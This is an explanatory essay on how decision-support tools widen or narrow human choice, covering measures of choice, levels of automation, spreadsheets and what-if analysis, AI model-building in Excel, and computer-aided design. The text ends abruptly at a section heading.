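# When decision tools widen human choice and when they narrow it

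## What it means for a tool to widen or narrow choice

A decision support tool is a computer program that helps people decide. It may gather facts, calculate the consequences of an action, list alternatives or recommend one of them. Examples include spreadsheets, flight planning software, Go programs, AI assistants and programs that mark suspicious spots on an X-ray.

Two tools can both be sold as decision support and still change their users' work in opposite ways. In an invented example, a dispatcher plans forty delivery routes every morning with a map and a pencil, and has time to consider two or three versions of each. One program lets her drag the stops into any order and immediately shows the driving time and fuel, so she tries ten or twelve versions of the routes she cares about. Another program calculates all forty routes, and she clicks a button to approve each one. Both programs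 save time, and both may well produce better routes than she did by hand. But she has more to decide with the first program than she had before, and much less with the second.

### Five measures

"More to decide" is still loose, because it can refer to at least five different things.

The first is the option set, meaning the alternatives a person considers before deciding, as opposed to all that exist. A van with ten stops can visit them in 3,628,800 orders. The dispatcher considers two or three of these with a pencil, about twelve with the first program, and one with the second.

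The decision count is the number of separate choices people make in a task, whatever their importance. It can mislead when taken alone. If every press of the "approve" button counts as a choice, the dispatcher still makes forty choices a morning, so her decision count is unchanged even though her option set has shrunk drastically.

A tool can leave a person with fewer decisions but more important ones. Suppose the company connects the second program directly to the vans, and the dispatcher now spends her mornings deciding which customers to promise an early delivery and whether to rent another van. She makes two or three decisions instead of forty, and each matters more than any single route did.

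A tool can also change who makes a decision. Someone has to decide how much an hour's delay weighs against a litre of fuel. The dispatcher with the pencil decided this herself, route by route and probably without noticing. In the second program, a programmer or the manager who configured the software decided it once for every route, and the dispatcher may not know that they did.

The last measure is the spread of choices: how much the final choices of different people facing the same problem differ. A standard way to put a number on it is entropy, a quantity from information theory:

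H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of people who chose a given option, the sum runs over every option that somebody chose, and the result is in bits. If ten people split five and five between two routes, H = −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit. If all ten choose the same route, p is 1 and log₂ 1 is 0, so H is 0. A split of nine to one gives about 0.47 bits, and ten people who choose ten different routes give log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. The formula doesn't measure how good the options are or how much they differ, so two routes that differ by one left turn count as fully different.

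The size of each person's option set does not determine the spread of choices across a group. If ten dispatchers each study twelve routes and all choose the fastest, the entropy of their choices is zero. If each instead takes a different route out of habit, without considering any alternative, the entropy is 3.32 bits, even though each option set contains only one route.

### Where computer support for judgment came from

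The idea that computers could assist human judgment took shape around 1960. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) described a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and evaluate the results, while the computer did the routine work in between. He based part of his case on a study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to keep track of what he did during working hours, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent that time looking things up, calculating, and plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. When he needed to compare six experimental results on how well people understand speech through noise, it took several hours to convert the measurements to a common form, after which he could see the answer in a few seconds.

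Licklider admitted that his sample was inadequate, but he observed that what he chose to attempt depended, to an embarrassing degree, on whether the clerical work was feasible rather than on whether he was capable of the thinking. If other people are like him, an unaided person's option set is already small, and a tool can enlarge it by making alternatives easier to examine, without proposing any.

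*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) gives a clear early description of a tool that would widen choice. Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, used "augmentation" to mean increasing a person's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems, including ones that had seemed insoluble. His example is an imaginary architect with a computer "clerk". The architect uses a screen to try out several basic layouts for a building on a steep hillside. He cuts an excavation, revises it, moves the whole structure about five feet, and looks at it from the road above. The clerk calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the roadway between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Each result gives the architect something further to decide.

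Licklider had also noticed the opposite arrangement in existing large control systems. Their designers had tried to automate everything and fallen short, and the human operators mainly did the jobs that the machine could not. He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines" and remarked that the people in them were there more to help than to be helped.

A decade later, Gorry and Scott Morton (1971) took up the question in business computing. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, they complained that fifteen years of computers in companies had done little to change how managers decide. They used the economist Herbert Simon's three phases of decision making: intelligence (finding out that something calls for a decision), design (inventing and analysing possible courses of action) and choice (selecting one). A decision is structured if people can write down a procedure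 for all three phases, semi-structured if they can do so for only one or two, and unstructured if they can do so for none. Gorry and Scott Morton expected interactive computers to help most with semi-structured decisions. They thought managers had plenty of information but too few ways to use it, and that managers could come up with only a very limited range of responses because their models of their own business were primitive.

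Gorry and Scott Morton's proposal was partly a programme for widening option sets, but they were quite willing to let the computer take over the design phase, where the option set takes shape, for some problems. When problems were hard to find and easy to solve, they proposed that the manager and the machine search together and that the computer then do the design and make the choice. They also expected the line between structured and unstructured problems to keep moving. Reordering stock had once been the job of a well-paid middle manager, whose skill could make a big difference to profits. By 1971 a formula for the most economical order size did it better than most people, on average and for standard items. Gorry and Scott Morton saw no threat to managers in this, because they believed that the supply of problems was infinite and that ten new ones waited behind each one solved. They gave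 no data for this. Whether managers lose out depends on how important the remaining decisions are and who gets to make them, so the claim could hold for managers as a group but fail for the man who used to reorder the stock.

*A Review and Critique of DSS* (Konsynski, Stohr and McGee, 1992) describes this as the foundation paper of the field of decision support systems (DSS). It takes the word "support" to mean that the systems should extend a manager's capabilities, not replace the manager. A wide view of the alternatives was an early selling point. *Decision Systems Redux* (Power, Heavin and Keenan, 2019) quotes Andrew Vazsonyi, who predicted in 1963 that project managers at an interactive terminal would examine "a wide panorama of suboptimum alternatives" and make better decisions as a result. The paper also traces how the subject split into decision support and decision automation, which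 handles repetitive matters such as setting prices or approving loans.

Ginzberg and Stohr's *Decision Support Systems* (1982) defined a decision support system as one for situations where automating the entire decision is "not possible or not desirable". If people keep a decision only because nobody can automate it yet, their share will shrink as technology advances, but better technology need not take it away if somebody wants them to have it. Ginzberg and Stohr also noticed that researchers had drifted towards defining these systems by their components or by how people build them, rather than by their effects on decisions, probably because those effects are so hard to measure.

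### Restrictiveness and guidance

The most useful term for describing those effects is restrictiveness, which Mark Silver, an information systems researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, used for how far a tool limits its users to a subset of all possible ways of deciding. Silver (1988), in *User Prescriptions of Decision Support System Restrictiveness*, pointed out that a manager who relies on a decision support system's functions has only such a subset, although people tend to think of the system as adding to what a manager can do. Every tool is restrictive to some extent because it has some functions and lacks others. For example, a route planner that calculates only time and fuel offers no way to weigh how well one driver gets on with the foreman at the loading dock.

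This is compatible with the view of Licklider and Engelbart, for whom the computer opened up possibilities, because the two views use different baselines. Silver compares the tool with the full range of possible decision processes, which nobody working unaided can cover either. The dispatcher with the first program works within a subset that its designer chose, but that subset still holds far more routes than she could have examined with a pencil. So whether a restrictive tool narrows its users' choice depends on what they did before and whether they still do any of it.

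Restrictiveness also depends on the user. Silver had people work with three decision support systems and rank them from most to least restrictive. Their rankings were significantly similar but also differed substantially, so a designer cannot determine a tool's full effect from its features alone. A restriction also affects only people who rely on the tool. *Facilitation, GSS, and Training as Sources of Process Restrictiveness and Guidance*, a laboratory study of group decision software, starts from the observation that groups often ignore both the software and the decision technique built into it, and keep making decisions the way they already know.

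Silver's second concept, decisional guidance, is how a tool informs or sways its users as they choose among the options it leaves open. In *Decisional Guidance for Computer-Based Decision Support*, Silver (1991) separates judgments about what to do next, such as which function to run, from judgments that call for a prediction or an evaluation, such as how heavy the traffic will be. A tool can guide either kind, even if its designer didn't intend it to. If the route planner lists five routes and users mostly click the top one, the sorting order is guidance, even if the programmer sorted by name because that was easiest.

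Effort influences choice in much the same way. *Evaluating the Impact of DSS, Cognitive Effort, and Incentives on Strategy Selection* builds on Silver's concepts and explains how tools change behaviour by changing how much work each way of deciding takes. If a program does one kind of comparison in a second and leaves users to do another by hand, they will drift towards the quick one, even though the program allows both. This is the clerical feasibility Licklider described, except that the tool's designer now decides what is feasible.

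Silver (1990) writes in *Decision Support Systems* that researchers agreed such systems change the people and organisations that use them, but disagreed on whether the designer should choose the direction of the change. In directed change, the designer builds the tool to move users towards a particular way of deciding. In nondirected change, the designer builds it to help users change how they decide, without setting the direction. Silver sets out four design strategies for directed change and five for nondirected change, all built from restrictiveness and guidance. For example, a company that wants every dispatcher to minimise fuel use might remove all other criteria from the screen, while one that wants dispatchers to find out what works might offer many criteria and show how each changes the route.

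### Levels of automation

Engineers who study cockpits and control rooms approached the same problem by looking at what the machine does. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. Automation is a matter of degree, though that definition makes it sound all-or-nothing. A level of automation is a point on a scale from a computer that offers no help to one that decides and acts alone. The best-known scale has ten levels. It originated in work on remotely operated undersea vehicles in the 1970s, and Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave it its standard form in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000).

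| Level | What the computer does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Finds the options, chooses and acts |
| 2 | Shows a complete set of options | Chooses from the whole set |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Chooses from the few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes it or looks for another |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time | Vetoes in time, or lets it happen |
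| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Learns what the computer reports |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | None |

The scale measures authority from level 5 upwards, though people usually read all of it that way. Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in how many alternatives the computer shows. At level 2 it shows all of them, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 one. The person has the final say at each of these levels, but the set of options shrinks, or at least the part of it that arrives without effort. A later flight-planning experiment compared three aids that differed in roughly this respect. The step from level 1 to level 2 may widen choice, since a complete list can contain options that an unaided person would never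 have thought of. More automation can therefore widen choice at the bottom of the scale and narrow it a step or two further up.

The scale does not measure the spread of choices or the importance of the decisions that remain. It also has to be applied separately to each function that a machine automates. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished four such functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A weather radar, for example, may acquire all the information but leave the decision entirely to a person.

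From level 4 up, the person's freedom depends on a willingness to override the tool, which means rejecting or reversing what it proposed or did. Two well-known problems stand in the way. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to treat the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well, when other evidence points the other way. Brittleness is the failure of a tool in situations its designers did not anticipate. Licklider wrote in 1960 that a computer following a set procedure needs somebody to foresee every alternative in advance. People would therefore have to handle the very improbable cases, which together are often too likely to neglect. The two problems are worst in combination, when the tool meets a case it cannot handle and the person goes along with it.

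Overriding a tool takes skill as much as willingness. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) observed that automation typically leaves the operator to monitor the process and take over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator can bring an industrial process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth around the target. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and the operator of an automated plant seldom uses them. Deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a tool has taken it over, can leave a person with the right to override the tool but little idea what to do next.

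### Why a wider range is not always better

A large set of options is not good in itself. Examining options takes time, and each further one tends to add less. Suppose an option's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a person examines n options and takes the best. The best of n scores n/(n + 1) on average, which is 0.5 for one option, 0.67 for two and 0.9 for nine. One more option raises that average by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). If the time spent examining an option is equivalent to losing 0.01 of quality, the ninth is just worth examining, because it adds 1/90, and the tenth is not, because it adds 1/110. If a tool reduces that loss to 0.001, it is worth examining 31 options.

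This is the arithmetic behind what-if analysis, in which people change a model's input to see how the results change. It also shows the appeal of the "approve" button. A program that examined all 31 options and displayed only the best would spare the person the remaining effort, and the person would lose nothing if the program ranked the options exactly as they would. If the ranking omits something that matters, the person has no other options to compare with the one displayed.

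Freedom to intervene can also do harm. Many companies let their staff adjust statistical forecasts of demand. Goodwin, Fildes, Lawrence and colleagues (2011) note in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* that the adjusted forecasts are often worse than they could be, because people make many unnecessary changes. But when the software in their experiment prohibited small adjustments, the forecasts became less accurate. People made fewer unnecessary changes, but they also held back from useful ones and made others too large. Variety in people's choices can also help or hurt. If ten dispatchers send ten vans to one address by ten different roads, some of the vans waste fuel, but if they all choose the road that one program recommends and a bridge on it is closed, every van arrives late.

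Some options are dangerous. Many hospital infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, limit the dose a nurse can enter. The limit rules out many possible doses, nearly all of which would hurt the patient. Occasionally a patient needs more than the limit allows, so the hospital must decide beforehand whether the nurse alone, a second nurse, or the pharmacist may lift it.

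## Spreadsheets

A spreadsheet program shows a grid of cells, each holding a label, a number, or a formula that calculates a number from other cells. When the user changes a number, the program recalculates the formulas that depend on it. It recommends nothing, like the program that showed the dispatcher the driving time and fuel for any route she wanted to try, but a spreadsheet's user also writes the calculation.

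Dan Bricklin thought of the electronic spreadsheet in the spring of 1978, as a first-year student at Harvard Business School. According to the Harvard Gazette's *A vision of computing's future* (2012), he was watching a professor sketch a complex business model and noticed that changing one parameter meant recalculating the entries after it. Bricklin told another story in the Computer History Museum's *PC Software Workshop* (2004), a recorded conversation among the people who made and sold his spreadsheet. For a group exercise, he ran down to the computer lab and wrote a short program to get the numbers. This took a long time, while a friend with a programmable pocket calculator had the answer right away. The lab's computer was no use for a question that came up during a discussion, because somebody had to write a program first.

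Bricklin and Bob Frankston, a programmer he knew from MIT, released VisiCalc in October 1979. It ran on the Apple II, which people then saw as a games machine.

### How VisiCalc worked

VisiCalc's columns had letters and its rows had numbers, so B3 was the third cell in the second column. In *Implementing VisiCalc*, Frankston recalls that he first imagined people around a table, all drawing graphics and formulas on a shared screen. Bricklin's prototype had a plain grid instead, and Frankston came to regard the grid as the breakthrough. Users didn't have to name each quantity, because its position identified it. At the Computer History Museum workshop, he added that the grid reduced interactivity and that removing features made the design feasible. In Silver's terms, the finished program was more restrictive than the one its designers had imagined, and people found it easier to use for that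 reason.

The program recalculated the sheet after every change, unless the user turned this off. It worked through the cells row by row or column by column. Following the dependencies between formulas would have been more accurate, but it needed more memory than the Apple II had. A formula that referred to a cell later in the order therefore used that cell's old value until the next recalculation. Frankston thought that ordinary sheets were simple enough for this to work, and that errors would usually be obvious at once.

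In describing the keyboard, he also writes that he wanted to give users an "illusion of infinite choice and freedom" while the program allowed only a few actions at any point. Pressing an arrow key in the middle of a formula pointed to another cell, but pressing it after a complete formula entered the formula and moved to the next cell. Few users noticed that the key had two functions, because only one of them made sense at each point.

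### The cost of one more alternative

In an invented example, a manager has to set the price of a desk lamp that costs $12 to make. She guesses that she would sell 1,000 a month at $20, and 100 fewer for every dollar she adds.

| Cell | Contents | Price of $20 | Price of $21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Price | 20 | 21 |
| B2 | Cost of one lamp | 12 | 12 |
| B3 | Lamps sold in a month: 3,000 − 100 × B1 | 1,000 | 900 |
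| B4 | Monthly profit: (B1 − B2) × B3 | 8,000 | 8,100 |

She types 21 over the 20 in B1, and the program updates B3 and B4. At $22 the profit is $8,000 again, so $21 is the best whole-dollar price.

Her full plan needs a column for each month, because lamps sell better in winter and she has to know when cash will be short. It lists volume, revenue, cost and profit for each month and for the year, so a new price changes 52 figures. If each figure takes 20 seconds with a calculator and pencil, she needs about 17 minutes to work out the plan for one price and another 17 to check her arithmetic. She can test thirteen prices in an eight-hour day. On the computer she needs perhaps half a minute to type a price and look at the result, so she could test 960 in the same time.

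Thirteen tests are enough to find the best price, though. She could try every whole dollar from $15 to $27 by hand and arrive at $21, just as she would with the computer. The computer makes a difference when she wants to vary several things together. Thirteen prices, three suppliers and four advertising budgets make 156 combinations, which would take her twelve days to test by hand and 78 minutes by computer. Without the computer, she would probably choose the supplier and budget first, from habit or a guess, and compare only prices.

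The saving in the example is about seventyfold, and at least one early user reported a similar one. The journalist Steven Levy (1984) interviewed spreadsheet users, including Don Jackson, a Cincinnati accountant with 40 to 50 clients, mostly small businesses. When Jackson worked on paper, he had to redo the whole sheet if a client wanted to know what would happen when an interest rate went from 15 to 18 per cent, and an employee then checked each figure. He said that work that took him twenty hours on paper took fifteen minutes with a spreadsheet.

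### What managers began to ask

Most of the users Levy met valued the chance to ask what-if questions more than the time they saved. Archie Barrett, who worked for the Armed Services Committee of the US House of Representatives, said there had barely been time to do the totals before. Now he could see what happened to the budget if the army ordered fewer tanks, or more. Allen Sneider, a partner in a Boston accounting firm, had a client who considered paying $12 million for an artificial turf factory but didn't buy it. While the client was deciding, they built a model that showed what would happen if they added a production line, raised wages, changed the mortgage rate or held more stock.

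Some users found options they had not known existed. Dick York, a property investor in California, was negotiating a lease under which he would pay a monthly rent plus a percentage of his profit. While building a spreadsheet model, he discovered a point at which accepting a higher rent would lower his total payment. The landlord had no spreadsheet and didn't know this.

Spreadsheets made what-if questions easy to answer, so people also explored options that others would have preferred nobody to consider. Levy imagines an executive who asks what would happen if the company dropped its pension plan, and then sees a large gain in hard figures. Before spreadsheets, somebody would have had to assign staff to the question for days, and perhaps explain why.

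Trying more alternatives was not always worth the time. Theodore Stein, an assistant vice president at the insurer Connecticut Mutual, admitted that he had gone past the point of diminishing returns and could not say how many hours he spent on his models. When each trial takes half a minute, people have little reason to stop after any particular one, even though the total time adds up.

### What didn't fit in a cell

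A spreadsheet compares options only on what somebody has expressed as a number. Levy retells a story from a management handbook about a restaurant owner named Maxwell, who was considering an expensive renovation. Maxwell ran fifteen scenarios, including one in which he invested the money elsewhere. Even in the best case, the restaurant would earn him hardly more than a money market fund. On those figures he should have left the business, but he loved the work, which the spreadsheet did not include, so he kept the restaurant without renovating it.

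Maxwell put the missing consideration back without difficulty. Levy thought a corporate executive would find this much harder, since ignoring such a clear result might end his career, but he gives no example of an executive who kept quiet for that reason. Frankston told Levy that people who would once have guessed now felt obliged to run the numbers, and that in a negotiation over a spreadsheet, a person could no longer object based on something he couldn't quite point to. If Frankston was right, people were considering more options but had fewer acceptable reasons for choosing among them, a loss that none of the five measures of choice captures.

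A guess can also be easy to overlook once it is part of a formula. The lamp manager assumed that each extra dollar would reduce sales by 100 lamps a month. If the true figure is 50, and she still sells 1,000 lamps at $20, the best price is $26, with a profit of $9,800 a month. At $21 she earns only $8,550. She can try 960 prices without discovering this, because she tests them all with the same guess. She would notice the danger only if she thought to vary the guess too.

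Other people are even less likely to notice. Mitch Kapor, whose company sold the rival spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3, told Levy that someone looking at the final results can't know the rules behind them unless somebody explains. Kapor overstated this slightly, because VisiCalc could display the formulas in place of the results. But a reader had to ask for them, and a printed page of results gave no reason to. Kapor knew of a venture capital firm that assumed people manipulated their spreadsheets, so it ran its own model to correct for this.

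Plain mistakes affect a choice only if they change which option looks best. Suppose the lamp manager forgets that she pays $9,000 a month in rent. Every price then looks $9,000 more profitable than it is, and $21 is still the best of them. The mistake doesn't affect her choice of price, but it is serious when she decides whether to sell the lamp at all, because the lamp loses $900 a month even at $21 and perhaps she should drop it. Levy cites a newspaper report from August 1984 about a Texas oil and gas company that fired several executives after errors in a spreadsheet model cost it millions of dollars in an acquisition.

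### Whether what-if analysis improves decisions

The users Levy interviewed were sure they made better decisions with a spreadsheet. In a 1991 study, the information systems researchers Fred Davis, Jeffrey Kottemann and William Remus tested whether such confidence was justified. About half of the participants did better with what-if analysis and the rest did worse, yet all but one thought the tool had helped.

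*Overconfidence in What-if Analysis* (Davis, Kottemann and colleagues, 1996) summarises two studies that followed in 1994. Participants scheduled production in a simulated factory, either unaided or with a model that predicted the results of schedules they tried out. With the model, they took significantly longer and their decisions were not significantly better, but they believed that what-if analysis was significantly more effective than working unaided.

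In part of this research, Davis and Kottemann also offered participants a simple but powerful decision rule. Participants saw no significant difference in effectiveness between following the rule and trying out schedules themselves. Davis and colleagues warn that people who overrate what-if analysis may use it instead of something that works better. What-if analysis gives people more to decide than a rule that calculates the answer, which they can only follow or override, but in a task like this one it may also give them worse results.

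Davis and colleagues attributed the overconfidence to the illusion of control, a term from the psychologist Ellen Langer. In 1975 Langer showed that people expect to succeed more often than the odds justify when a game of chance has features normally associated with skill. One such feature is active involvement, which what-if analysis requires because users type in the values themselves. The researchers also saw a second possible cause. Someone who has seen many simulated results, some of them good, can easily imagine a good result and may therefore think it likely.

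A proposed experiment would test whether involvement or imagination raises people's confidence. Everyone would receive the same ten scenarios, but only half of the participants would type them into the model, and half of each group would see its predictions. The cause would be involvement if typing alone raised confidence, and imagination if seeing the predictions did.

In a later experiment, reported in *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control* (Kahai, Solieri and Felo, 1998), participants who expected more success were more satisfied, in a better mood and less inclined to think further before deciding. If they did want to do more work, they tended to prefer refining their existing model to building another. That preference can limit the options they consider, because a refined model keeps its original structure. In that frame of mind, the lamp manager would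 try prices in steps of ten cents and leave her guess about sales unchanged. But the differences in expectation that the experimenters induced were not associated with differences in performance, so the overconfidence did no measurable harm in this task.

In another experiment, participants managed a company's liquid assets for 24 periods. All of them could see graphs of the assets' performance, and half could also use a what-if tool. *The effect of decision support systems on managerial performance and decision confidence* reports that the two groups generally did not differ significantly in performance or confidence. However, the best and worst quarters of the what-if users were both significantly more confident than their counterparts without the tool. This extra confidence may have been justified for the best quarter, but it was not for the worst.

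Other researchers did find gains. Sharda, Barr and McDonnell (1988), in *Decision Support System Effectiveness*, had teams of three students in a business strategy course run a simulated company for eight weeks. Only the teams in one of the course's two sections had a decision support system. Those teams made significantly more effective decisions. They took longer at first, but the difference disappeared after the third week, so shorter experiments may end while people are still learning the tool. Because all the supported teams were in the same section, other differences between the sections could have contributed to the result.

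Sharda and colleagues also asked the teams how many alternatives they had investigated. The teams with the tool reported more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their better results may have come from choosing more wisely from a similar number of options, or the self-reports may have been too rough to show a real increase.

Davis and colleagues list further studies, some of which found gains, some losses and some no difference. A more recent experiment helps explain why results might vary so much. Nadj, Maedche and Schieder (2020), in *The effect of interactive analytical dashboard features on situation awareness*, asked 83 graduate students to plan four weeks of bicycle production with a limited supply of parts. Each student did this twice, once with each of two dashboards (screens that bring together the main figures for a task), in random order. Both dashboards let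 students filter the data and examine details. One also had a what-if chart that immediately showed in red which parts would be short or left over under the current plan.

The students made an average of 2.82 errors per plan without the chart and 2.18 with it, a fall of 23 per cent, which the researchers class as a small effect. But the chart also reduced their situation awareness, meaning their knowledge of what was happening in the task. To measure this, the researchers blanked the screen four times per session and asked three questions each time, such as how many units of a certain part the orders required. Students with the chart answered fewer questions correctly and, according to an eye tracker, spent less time looking at the relevant parts of the screen. With either dashboard, students with greater awareness made fewer errors.

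The chart showed students whether the parts would suffice, which they would otherwise have had to work out from a mass of data. By contrast, a prediction of next month's sales is only as good as the guess behind it, and trying more plans against it doesn't improve the guess. This difference may be why what-if analysis helps in some tasks and mostly raises confidence in others, though none of these experiments compared the two kinds of task directly.

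### Who gained the decisions

At Connecticut Mutual, a central data processing department used to produce the figures, and the rest of the company was generally dissatisfied with the results. Stein told Levy that the chief financial officer wanted information his experts had trouble providing. The officer took an Apple and a copy of VisiCalc home for the weekend, and on Monday he showed the experts how he had got the information himself. The following week they all came to learn VisiCalc. Junior analysts could also now write a fifty-page report recommending a course of action to a client without help from secretaries or data processing, and the specialists no longer decided which questions were worth answering.

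Lower-ranking employees had less reason to welcome spreadsheets. Companies used them to track the performance of truck drivers and salespeople week by week, and when money was short, a manager could find the worst performers with a few keystrokes. Managers now had a new decision to make, which gave salespeople a new reason to worry.

The longer-term effect on clerks is easier to measure. David Autor and Neil Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) compares two occupations that involved a lot of routine work with figures in 1980 and that computers changed greatly over the next four decades. The table shows average hourly wages, adjusted for inflation.

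| Occupation | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Hourly wage in 1980 | Hourly wage in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Employment of accounting clerks fell by 32 per cent while their wages rose by 39 per cent, whereas employment of inventory clerks rose by 175 per cent while their wages fell by 13 per cent. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson attribute the contrast to which tasks the computers took over. They explain that accounting software removed the easy part of an accounting clerk's job, filing and basic arithmetic, and left the difficult reconciliations and the problem-solving. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so those who could earned more. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over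 the hard part of an inventory clerk's job, the tracking and the price calculations, and left the counting and stocking. More people could do that work, and wages fell as they entered it.

A smaller number of accounting clerks probably make more important decisions each, while a much larger number of inventory clerks decide less. Autor and Thompson quote a worker who went undercover in an Amazon warehouse in 2013 and reported that "we don't think for ourselves". But they measured jobs, wages and the expertise that tasks require, not decisions, so the effect on clerks' decisions is an inference from their figures.

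The figures also measure computerization in general. Spreadsheets were one program among many in these offices and warehouses, and the data don't isolate their share. Autor and Thompson mention that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each clerk became more productive, so companies needed fewer of them.

### AI that builds the model

People have used spreadsheet models built by others since the first years of VisiCalc. Levy's users copied and exchanged ready-made spreadsheets, called templates. After Sneider's client decided against the turf factory, he went into business buying and selling them. Whoever builds a template decides which factors count, and everyone who fills it in adopts that decision, often without thinking about it.

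AI features inside spreadsheets can produce such a template for any problem on request. In 2025 Microsoft introduced an agent mode in Excel, which builds and edits a workbook from written instructions, and Anthropic released Claude for Excel, an add-in that does similar work. VisiCalc had let managers build models without a programmer, and these features let people get a model without writing any formulas.

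If the lamp manager asks the AI for a pricing model, it has to put something in B3. It may ask her how sales respond to price, or it may fill in a plausible number. If it fills in the number, she can still try as many prices as she likes, but she didn't make the guess that determines which price looks best. When she typed 100 into the formula herself, she at least knew it was a guess. A good model would keep that number in its own labeled cell so she could find and change it.

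The same features could also widen her choice in a way that VisiCalc did not. Participants in Kahai and colleagues' experiment tended to refine the model they had, and building another was a lot of work. Now she can ask the AI for a second model that treats sales differently, or for one that a sceptical competitor might build, and compare the prices that come out best in each. Whether people do this depends partly on whether they think to ask. If most of them accept the first model, and the AI gives similar models to everyone with a similar question, companies' choices could become more alike, as people's ideas did in some experiments with AI.

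## Computer-aided design

Computer-aided design (CAD) programs let engineers and architects draw or model an object on a screen before anyone makes it. Ivan Sutherland, a doctoral student at MIT, built an early one, Sketchpad, in 1963. It let a user draw with a light pen and could keep two lines parallel while the user moved them.

Many of the programs that companies later bought were closer to electronic drawing boards. A drafting program stores lines, arcs and text, which makes them quick to copy or erase. But the front and side views of a part are separate drawings, so a drafter who moves a hole in one has to remember to move it in the other. A 3D solid model describes the volume the part fills, so the program can calculate every view, the part's weight, and whether it collides with neighbouring parts.

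A parametric model contains the relations between dimensions. The designer enters some dimensions as numbers and the rest as formulas, so changing one dimension updates those that depend on it, as in a spreadsheet. Pro/ENGINEER, released in the late 1980s, made this way of working common in mechanical engineering.

### A new diameter and a new idea

In an invented example, an engineer designs a block that holds a vertical pipe against a wall. The pipe runs through a hole in the block, and a screw on each side of the hole fastens the block to the wall. She enters the pipe's diameter and four formulas, all in millimetres.

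| Dimension | Formula | 30 mm pipe | 40 mm pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter of the hole | Pipe + 1 | 31 | 41 |
| Depth of the block, out from the wall | Hole + 12 | 43 | 53 |
| Distance between the screws | Hole + 20 | 51 | 61 |
| Width of the block | Distance between the screws + 16 | 67 | 77 |

When the customer switches to a thicker pipe, the designer changes the dimension from 30 to 40. The program rebuilds the block, its drawings and the matching screw holes in the wall panel within ten seconds. This might have taken her an hour at a drawing board.

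Then a colleague suggests a clip that the pipe snaps into. It needs an open front, two flexible arms and a single screw behind the pipe, so none of the four formulas applies. She has to delete the block, model the clip, work out which of its dimensions should drive the others, and repair the wall panel, which still refers to two holes that no longer exist. Suppose this takes three hours, as it would have at the drawing board. Switching to the clip used to take three times as long as changing the diameter, and now it takes about a thousand times as long.

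As with spreadsheets, people try more of whatever has become easy to try, and here only one kind of change has become easier. The clip is no harder to design than before, but in a free afternoon the engineer can now examine either hundreds of blocks or one clip. She could end up with far more options that are all based on the same idea.

### Shapes that nobody could build before

CAD has also made some new options practical. The Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao, which opened in 1997, has curved titanium walls that would be very hard to describe with ordinary plans and elevations. Its architect, Frank Gehry, worked out the shapes by hand in physical models. His staff then traced the models' surfaces into CATIA, a program the French manufacturer Dassault had developed for aircraft. With the curves in mathematical form, engineers could calculate the steel frame, and contractors could price and cut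 the pieces.

Gehry could imagine the building without a computer, but he needed one to keep the design a viable option once someone asked what it would cost. An architect with the same cardboard model in 1960 would probably have had to simplify it.

The speed of CAD can also help designers find ideas. Vasantha et al. (2014), in *Influences of Design tools on the Original and Redesign process*, review earlier comparisons of CAD with pencil and paper. Most found paper better for early ideas, but one found that designers saw new possibilities in their own work more often with CAD, because they could quickly change something and see the result.

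### The rocket team

Robertson and Radcliffe (2009), in *Impact of CAD tools on creative problem solving in engineering design*, give a detailed account of CAD's effects in the workplace. One of them joined a team of six engineers who were designing, building and testing an experimental rocket engine with little time or money. He worked there part time for twelve months and later full time for eight, taking notes on what his colleagues did. Three of the six used an advanced 3D program, while the others used a basic 2D one for much less of their day.

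The researchers identified four mechanisms from these notes. The clearly helpful one was that CAD made it much easier for the team to visualise and communicate ideas. But several people crowded around a monitor did not brainstorm well, and a detailed model looked so complete that it discouraged further ideas.

Robertson and Radcliffe named another mechanism circumscribed thinking, which worked in two directions. Under time pressure, the engineers sometimes chose what was easiest to model over what best met the design criteria. This is restrictiveness in Silver's sense, with much of the restriction coming from the effort required. Later, as the 3D users gained skill, they made more complex shapes and began to aim for perfection where something simple would have been enough. Robertson and Radcliffe call this the "positive" form, although it can waste resources.

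The researchers use the term "bounded ideation" for the loss of ideas that comes from spending most of the day at a CAD workstation, where tedious drafting and software bugs drain people's motivation. The engineers who did not use the advanced program produced more ideas, and the best setting for ideas was a small meeting away from the computers, with a lot of sketching. The researchers compared three people with three others and did not try to measure anyone's creativity.

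The last mechanism, premature fixation, is the problem with the block and the clip. As the rocket models became more detailed, the team grew resistant to any idea that would change the models' underlying structure, even one that would have solved many problems or reduced the project's overall risk.

### The survey of CAD users

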